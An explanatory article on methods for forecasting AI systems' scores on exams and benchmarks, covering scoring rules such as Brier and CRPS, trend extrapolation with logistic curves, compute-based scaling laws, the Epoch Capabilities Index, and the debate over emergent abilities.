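# Forecasting AI scores on advanced academic exams: methods and track record

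## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI exam scores means predicting how well the best AI systems will do on a hard test, or when they will reach a given score. Researchers publish such forecasts, as do members of forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Because a test score is a number with a date, anyone can later measure how far off a forecast was, whereas many other predictions about AI are too vague to check.

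### Human exams and benchmarks

Human exams are used to select or rank people. Bar and medical licensing exams help determine who can practice law or medicine, universities use entrance exams to allocate places, and olympiads rank the strongest school-age problem solvers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. They often write it to look like an exam or fill it with old exam questions.

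A language model's score on a human exam may not mean the same thing as a person's score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that test builders choose the questions and set the scoring based on how people in a particular population answer, so a result such as "90th percentile" ranks a candidate against other candidates. Attorneys judge written answers on the bar exam, as *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) notes, and it may not be feasible to mark a model's answers in the same way. A benchmark score is usually just the share of correct answers, so subjects with more questions count for more. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic subjects, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions by Sühr and colleagues' count, so law weighs almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average.

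They object to reading human traits into scores, but a forecast of the score can come true whether or not they are right. A forecast about a human exam does need more detail, though. Bar and medical exam results usually appear as a percentile or as a pass at one sitting, according to *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), which tested a model on the licensing exam for US nuclear reactor operators. Anyone who predicts that an AI will "pass" has to state the pass mark and who grades the exam.

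These forecasts nearly always concern frontier models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses the term for very powerful models that are among the most capable currently available to the public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold of size or computing power, and lets the boundary move with the technology. A model that a company has built but not released can therefore count as frontier under the second definition but not the first, and careful question writers specify whether to include such a model. A multimodal model takes images as well as text, so it can read the graphs, circuit diagrams and X-rays that many exams contain.

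### Three kinds of question

In some questions, forecasters predict the score on a fixed date. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), for example, is about the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. In others, such as Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, they predict when AI will reach a given score on the same benchmark. A question can also be about the score of a single upcoming model. Manifold had a market like this on OpenAI's o3, alongside its *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*.

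A forecast of how the best score will rise over time can answer both score questions and date questions. If the best score can only go up, the chance that it is 80% or more on 31 December equals the chance that some system reaches 80% by then. The size of an error in the date depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best score climbs three points a month, a forecaster who is six points off on the score is two months off on the date. Near the top of the scale, where gains may slow to a point a year, an error of one point in the score is an error of a year in the date. A question about a named model removes the uncertainty over what other companies will release, but the forecaster has to guess whether the developer will run the test and publish the result.

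### Test conditions and resolution

Test conditions are the rules a system was tested under: whether it had tools such as web search, how many attempts it had, whether it answered the full test or just the text-only part, and who graded the answers. Resolution means settling a forecasting question using the source and rules that its writer named in advance.

Early figures for Humanity's Last Exam show how much can hang on them. The background to Manifold's 95% question lists 13% for OpenAI's o3-mini on text-only questions, and 26.6% for Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web as it works. Take the forecast "AI will have passed 20% by early 2025". On those figures it is right if browsing counts and wrong if the rules admit only the text-only result without it. (The gap does not measure what browsing adds, since the figures come from different systems.)

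Question writers choose different versions of the exam and different sources for the scores. Good Judgment Open uses the text column of a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the exam, as it stands at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on the closing day. Manifold's best-performance market for 2025 specified the multimodal version and a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, with a consensus of reliable sources as the fallback if the leaderboard went out of date. Two people with the same view of AI progress could both be right while giving different answers under the two sets of rules.

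Sources also change their tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own evaluations, now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy test. The firm's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. Models get one attempt at each question and no tools, and a language model checks their answers. A forecasting question that relied on this index before the switch would have needed a rule for handling the change.

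### Contamination and wrong answer keys

Even under fixed rules, a score can be misleadingly high or low. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found signs of contamination in popular models. Its own benchmark, which tests how well AI systems forecast, avoids contamination by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. An exam board that writes a new exam every year provides much the same protection while the exam is new.

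An answer-key error is a wrong official answer to an exam question. It lowers scores because a system that solves the question correctly loses the mark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on several statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. On the ACTM exam, a high-school test, the official answers to two of the 25 multiple-choice questions were wrong, so a flawless candidate would have scored 92% on that part.

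Benchmarks also contain errors that affect scores. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam than on the original. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had reused faulty questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Grading can be wrong even when the answer key is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes automatic graders that rejected correct answers because the model had written them in a different but equivalent mathematical form.

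These faults matter most for forecasts of very high scores. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system can score 95% only by giving some of those wrong answers.

### Medians, intervals and calibration

A forecast must state probabilities to be scored properly. For a numerical question, the forecaster spreads probability over the possible results. The median forecast is the value that the forecaster or group thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and an interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the result. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), about the full Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, 14 forecasters at one point had a median of 64.6%, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 50.6% to 75.1%. They saw a one-in-four chance of a score below that range and the same chance of one above it. On Manifold's *Humanity's Last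 Exam score in 2025?*, traders made a similar kind of forecast using a series of thresholds, putting 93% on a score above 25%, 55% on one above 50% and 18% on one above 75%.

The simplest check on a forecast is the distance between its median and the result. elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022), posted on Metaculus in February 2022, was about the hard part of a reading test with long passages. The community forecast was 80.6 and the result, at the start of 2025, was 69.7, so the forecasters were 10.9 points too high. This distance doesn't account for how sure they were, but the percentile of the outcome does, because it is the probability that the forecaster had placed at or below the actual result. A miss of 11 points is ordinary for someone whose interval ran from 55 to 95 but a bad failure for someone whose interval ran from 78 to 83.

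Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. About half of numerical results fall between her 25th and 75th percentiles, and over many questions the results are spread evenly across the percentiles of her forecasts. If well over 10% of results land above her 90th percentile, she has expected too little progress and been too confident.

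### Scoring rules

For yes/no questions a standard measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that any AI will reach 80% on some exam by the end of the year, and another gives 70%. If an AI reaches 80%, their scores are (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not an AI reaches 80%, and Karger and colleagues give this value for an uninformed forecast.

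Over many questions, the average Brier score rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always forecasting the overall frequency of events, but that such forecasts carry no information. Suppose six of ten questions resolve yes. One forecaster says 60% every time. Another says 80% on five questions, of which four resolve yes, and 40% on the other five, of which two do. Both are calibrated, but the second has a better (lower) average score, 0.20 compared with 0.24.

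A scoring rule should also give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a natural-looking rule that fails this test, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. If the question is whether the next roll of a die will be a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score is proper, so it does not reward exaggeration.

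Numerical forecasts need a rule that gives credit for near misses. The one that researchers use most, according to Arnold and colleagues, is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write *F*(*z*) for the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of *z* or less, and *y* for the actual result:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

The term 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 when the result is at or below *z*, and 0 otherwise. The squared term at each *z* is therefore the Brier score for the yes/no question "will the result be *z* or less?", and the integral adds up these scores along the whole scale. The total is in the units of the exam, and lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery show that if a forecaster names a single number with complete certainty, the total equals the distance between that number and the result.

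Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance each to best scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the result is 70. A perfect forecast would have *F* at 0 below 70 and at 1 from 70 up. Her *F* is 0.25 between 50 and 60, which adds 0.25² × 10 = 0.625 to her CRPS; 0.5 between 60 and 70, which adds 0.5² × 10 = 2.5; and 0.75 between 70 and 80, which adds (1 − 0.75)² × 10 = 0.625. Her CRPS is the total, 3.75 points. The table compares her with two others whose forecasts also center on 65.

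| Forecast (invented) | CRPS if the result is 70 | CRPS if the result is 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 65, with certainty | 5 | 30 |
| 25% each on 50, 60, 70, 80 | 3.75 | 23.75 |
| 25% each on 35, 55, 75, 95 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

Of the three forecasts, the widest scores worst when the result is near the middle and best when it is far from it. The moderately spread forecast scores better than the one made with certainty in both cases.

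Metaculus builds its scores on another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened or, for a numerical question, of the probability density at the result. Higher log scores are better, and the rule heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. In Metaculus' own example, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. A single result proves little under any of these rules. A forecaster who recklessly says 99% outscores one who sensibly says 80% whenever the event happens, so it takes a run of questions to reveal the overconfidence.

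### Base rates and two plain rivals

Before studying a particular model, a forecaster can look at how similar cases turned out. Psychologists call this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which is an estimate from the details of the case at hand. The reference class is the set of comparable past cases, and the base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened in them. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* remarks that people often use the two terms interchangeably. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both views with equal skill.

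The hard part is choosing the reference class. Suppose the best system scores 8% on a new benchmark, and we want to forecast how far the top score will rise in a year. The class could be all benchmarks whose makers launched them as very hard, only those in mathematics, or only those where the first top score was below 10%. The typical first-year gain might be 15 points in one class and 45 in another. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. This is sound advice, but more than one class may fit it. The forecaster still has to decide which cases count as similar, and *Multitudinous outside views* complains that this judgment reintroduces the inside view. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman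 suggested taking several classes, trusting the estimate more if they agree, and thinking harder if they do not.

A forecaster who takes the outside view can miss outcomes beyond any precedent, whatever reference class they choose, and a new generation of AI models may produce such an outcome.

Two baseline forecasts need almost no judgment. "No change" predicts that the latest value will stay where it is, and "continue the trend" adds the average past change to it. Professional forecasters often fail to beat them. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter from a forecasting textbook, cites a finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on "no change". *Forecasting* (2020) reports that "no change" also beats the great majority of professionals in stock markets. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each step is unpredictable noise, no method can do better than "no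 change". *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) concludes that nobody can judge a complex method without comparing it to this baseline.

The best AI score on an exam cannot fall as long as the test and the source of the scores stay the same. "No change" is therefore the lowest possible result, and a slightly more optimistic forecast is often enough to beat it. A forecast that extends the past trend is harder to beat. Suppose the best score was 40% two years ago and 52% a year ago. For today's score, "no change" predicted 52%, the trend predicted 64% and an expert predicted 67%. If the actual score is 60%, the expert missed by 7 points, "no change" by 8 and the trend by 4.

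A skill score puts such comparisons on one scale. When zero error means a perfect forecast, the skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the rival's. A perfect forecast gets 1, a tie gets 0, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse than the rival. The expert's skill is 0.125 against "no change" and −0.75 against the trend. Gneiting and Raftery caution that raw averages are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, since easier questions lead to better averages.

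A rising straight line eventually exceeds the maximum score of 100%. At 12 points a year, the trend in this example would reach 112% in four years. Forecasters who extrapolate therefore often fit a curve that flattens towards the top of the scale.

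## Predicting scores from trends, computing power and other tests

To extrapolate exam scores, forecasters can plot past scores against the calendar, against the amount of computation that went into each model, or against the same models' results on other tests. (Others list the improvements they expect and add up the gains, as some did for MATH and MMLU.)

### An S-shaped curve over time

The curve that forecasters usually fit to scores over time is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between a floor and a ceiling. Write *s* for the best score at time *t*, *L* for the floor and *U* for the ceiling:

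*s* = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The floor is the score that guessing would produce, which is 25% when every question has four options and close to zero when models have to write out an answer. The ceiling is 100%, or less if some official answers are wrong. The score is halfway between floor and ceiling at time *t*₀, and a larger *k* means a steeper rise. Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

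ln((*s* − *L*) / (*U* − *s*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

If the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal steps in log-odds add fewer points near the top. A forecaster converts past scores to log-odds, extends the straight line to the forecast date and converts the result back to a score.

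For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. With a floor of zero, these scores have log-odds of −0.245 and 0.735. The log-odds rose by 0.98 in 22 months, or 0.535 a year. Adding one year's rise to the latest value gives 1.270, which is a forecast score of 78.1% for March 2023. With a floor of 25%, the score expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, the two values are −1.088 and 0.274, the yearly rise is 0.743, and the forecast is 80.1%.

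GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, scored 86.4%, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Other reasonable choices, such as replacing Chinchilla with Flan-PaLM, would have made little difference, as the table shows. Flan-PaLM, a Google model from October 2022, had the best published score before GPT-4.

| Method | Forecast for March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 80.5% |
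| Logistic, no floor | 78.1% |
| Logistic, 25% floor | 80.1% |
| Logistic, 25% floor, 95% ceiling | 79.1% |
| Logistic, 25% floor, GPT-3's score dated to MMLU's publication in September 2020 | 82.4% |
| Logistic, 25% floor, Flan-PaLM's 75.2% in place of Chinchilla | 80.0% |
| **Actual score (GPT-4)** | **86.4%** |

All six forecasts are 4 to 8 points too low. The logistic curve with a 25% floor does not reach GPT-4's score of 86.4% until November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 was released. A line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so a fit to two points gives no way to estimate its likely error.

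The logistic curve did no better here than a straight line because MMLU scores were in the middle of the scale, where the curve is nearly straight. By March 2025, however, the straight line would have reached an impossible 106%, while the logistic curve with the guessing floor would have reached 94%.

Forecasts can miss by much more when they start from scores near the floor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) for the point that prediction is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. For example, on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4 scored 1% and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 7%, according to results collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A straight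 line in log-odds through those scores gives about 21% for December 2024, but OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 73%.

Forecasts based on small scores are unreliable because a single extra correct answer can change the slope a lot. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the forecast would have been 15%. The larger problem was that o1 was a new kind of system, one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long series of steps before answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the assumption of continuity as a basic limit of trend extrapolation, because it means the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

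Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give old results. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared two simple ways to forecast how models would perform in the next year or month: averaging all earlier results, and assuming no change from the most recent one. Assuming no change cut the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. An average gives a model from years ago as much weight as the newest, which makes it less accurate when scores are rising.

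### Predicting from training compute

More training computation usually improves a model, whereas the passing of time does not. Researchers measure this "training compute" by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so it can forecast scores from compute without guessing at dates.

The best-established relationship is between compute and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Before it had any results from GPT-4's training, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models that it had built in the same way:

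*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss closely matched it.

Loss is hard to translate into an exam result, so OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these over the problems, and found that the result followed an approximate power law:

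−mean(ln(pass rate)) = *αC*^(−*k*)

For example, suppose the left side is 4.0 for a model with one ten-thousandth of the planned compute and 2.4 for a model with one thousandth (both figures are invented). Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the left side by 0.6. The full run has a thousand times the compute of the second model, so the forecast is 2.4 × 0.6³ = 0.52, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 60%.

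Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its scores on HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results it plotted. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

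This was a real forecast across a large gap in compute, but the method only works for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible when the outcome is misleading. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The technical report includes GPT-4's results on about thirty human exams, including the bar exam, but no advance predictions for any of them.

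Researchers outside the labs can do something similar with published models by fitting a logistic curve to benchmark scores against the logarithm of training compute. Owen did this with models from several developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that some developers get much more out of the same compute than others, so models from different developers do not lie on one curve. The method is also harder to use when developers keep their training compute secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

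To predict a score on a particular date from compute, forecasters also need to predict how fast compute will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the growth in compute for frontier models at fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 15 to 20 months.

Even a perfect forecast of compute would not account for better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year, but this is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. If the central figure is right, better methods account for about half of the yearly gain in the best models' ability, and score forecasts based on compute alone will be too low.

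Developers have more tools for forecasting a training run than they did in 2023. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares several, including power-law fits, general-purpose time-series models, predictors that learn from a lab's past runs, and language models that read a description of the run along with its curve.

### Predicting one test from others

Ruan and colleagues predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so they do not need compute figures. They call these relationships observational scaling laws because they come from existing models and require no new training.

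"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzes the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models that a developer built in the same way at different sizes. The paper uses principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted averages that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A single average captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three captured about 97%. A model that does well on one of these tests therefore usually does well on the rest.

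Call the three averages *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. The predicted score on a new test is a logistic function of their weighted sum:

predicted score = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

The researchers estimate the weights from models that have already taken the new test. Within each model family, the main average rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A developer planning a bigger version of an existing model can therefore use the planned compute to predict the averages, then use the averages to predict the score.

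In the main test of the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the weights on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They set the cutoff between the two groups at the compute used to train Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by lowering the cutoff to a quarter of its original level and dropping GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that might have made the scores too easy to predict. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, and much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. In a separate test on agent benchmarks, where models carry out tasks over many steps, the method predicted GPT-4's results from those of much weaker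 models.

The researchers also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, the most capable open model at the time. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than the first test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist. But the check covered only four months and ended just before the first reasoning models came out.

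The method is also limited to estimating a missing score for a model whose other scores are known. Most forecasters want to predict something broader, such as the best score any model will have next December, and for that they still need to know how capable the best model will be by then.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models from different years on one scale, so a forecaster can extend the trend in overall ability and use it to predict scores on a particular test. A single benchmark doesn't distinguish between models for long enough to show that trend. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the newest models all get nearly everything right on older benchmarks.

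The index borrows from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. In that theory the items are individual questions. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treat each benchmark as a single item instead, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α*_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

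*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

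All three quantities are calculated from the scores alone, without release dates or compute figures, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models share tests with each of them.

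Epoch AI now fits the same formula with a Bayesian method, which also gives an uncertainty range for each value. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The index has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

A forecaster uses the formula to convert an index value into an expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model with an index value of 150 has an expected score of σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = 72%. The last row of the table assumes that the index rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend.

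| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The index can therefore help to predict how long a new test will last, which two early scores on the test itself cannot do reliably. But the new test's slope and difficulty are also estimates, and they are poor when nearly all models still score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, a forecaster who relied on those difficulties would expect scores to rise later than they actually will.

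A single number also hides differences between models of similar overall ability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 25 it explained 71%. The remainder can be large for an individual exam. In one set of results from Epoch AI, three models had an index value of 138.6, but on the OTIS Mock AIME Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, o3-mini scored 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%. (The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is from a run without its extended reasoning mode.)

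Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. They suggest that developers concentrate on different abilities. A general index could therefore mispredict which company's model will come first on an exam full of diagrams, and by how much. Ho and colleagues say that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better in such cases.

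### How the index trend has held up

Ho and colleagues tested their approach by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the least favorable starting date, because the first reasoning models came out that month and every later model that set a new record was a reasoning model.

Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting when progress speeds up. In simulated data where the pace suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where progress had not sped up. In the real data, it placed a break in April 2024, after which the yearly gain was almost twice as large.

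In an analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch AI also published a forecast by extending the line for reasoning models to later dates. For the second week of November 2026, the line's value was 168, and the 90% interval for the next record-setting model was about 164 to 174.

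Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it an index value of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. That was 6 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and at the top of the 90% interval. A calibrated forecaster expects one result in twenty to land above such an interval, so this does not show that the trend has changed. However, this is the second time that extending the index trend has produced a forecast that was too low.

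An error in the index can become a much larger error in an exam score. On an invented exam with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.15, the trend value of 168 gives an expected score of 61%, and the interval from 164 to 174 gives a range from 46% to 79%. This range does not allow for differences between models with the same index value. A forecaster who missed the arrival of reasoning models and extended the older, slower line would predict an index of only about 146 by November 2026, and therefore a score of 5% on this exam, whereas a model at 174 should score 79%.

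Epoch AI's interval accounts for uncertainty in the slope and for how far past models have fallen from the line, but not for another change in slope. Forecasters who think such a change is likely would need a wider interval.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

All these methods rely on ability improving smoothly enough for weaker models' results to help predict those of stronger ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described cases where this seemed to fail because scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models was not enough to predict such abilities.

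Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. They considered tasks such as adding large numbers, where the model gets credit only if every digit of the answer is right. If each digit independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance of getting a five-digit answer right is *p*⁵. The table shows what happens when *p* rises steadily.

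| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

As *p* improves, the number of wrong digits falls in proportion, while the share of perfect answers stays low and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates this effect. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will usually score zero on 50 questions, and researchers may conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

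Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family to test whether sudden jumps in scores come from the way answers are scored. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores improved gradually. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct.

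Other researchers have disputed how far this explanation goes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, even under other metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the use of the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had offered as a smooth alternative for multiple-choice tests. On a test with four options, where the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four, a model that always puts 100% on the first option gets an average of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each gets 0.75, which is much better, although neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore have nothing to do with the ability the test is supposed to measure.

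The same paper found that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, even when measured with smoother metrics. It proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. If this is right, then since loss is predictable, a forecaster who knows the threshold can predict when the ability will appear, though finding the threshold before any model has crossed it is harder.

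Results from Ruan and colleagues support the view that many apparent jumps in scores are steep but smooth increases. They point out that earlier studies often had only about five models spread over a huge range of sizes, and that a steep S-shaped curve looks like a sudden jump with so few points. With dozens of models, they could see the curve and often predict where the steep part would begin, using the scores of models that did barely better than chance.

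This helps exam forecasters only up to a point, because they must predict scores under the exam's own marking rules. Those rules may give no credit for an answer with four of its five digits right, even if another metric would produce a smoother trend. A forecaster can extrapolate a smooth quantity, such as the chance of getting each step right, and then calculate the exam score from it, but this calculation magnifies errors. In the example above, a forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per digit when the true figure is 95% will predict a score of 59%, and the model will score 77%.

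### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so a jump in scores can't be explained by the need to get every digit of an answer right. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in how researchers calculate the score. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU.

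The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The researcher then keeps only the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is scored as either right or wrong.

The original probability of the correct answer rises quite predictably with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between the logarithm of this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

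Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong options as well as the correct one. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 6%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 24%. A forecaster might correctly predict that the probability of the correct answer would double, but not that the larger model would get the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score does not solve this, because the wrong options affect that score as well.

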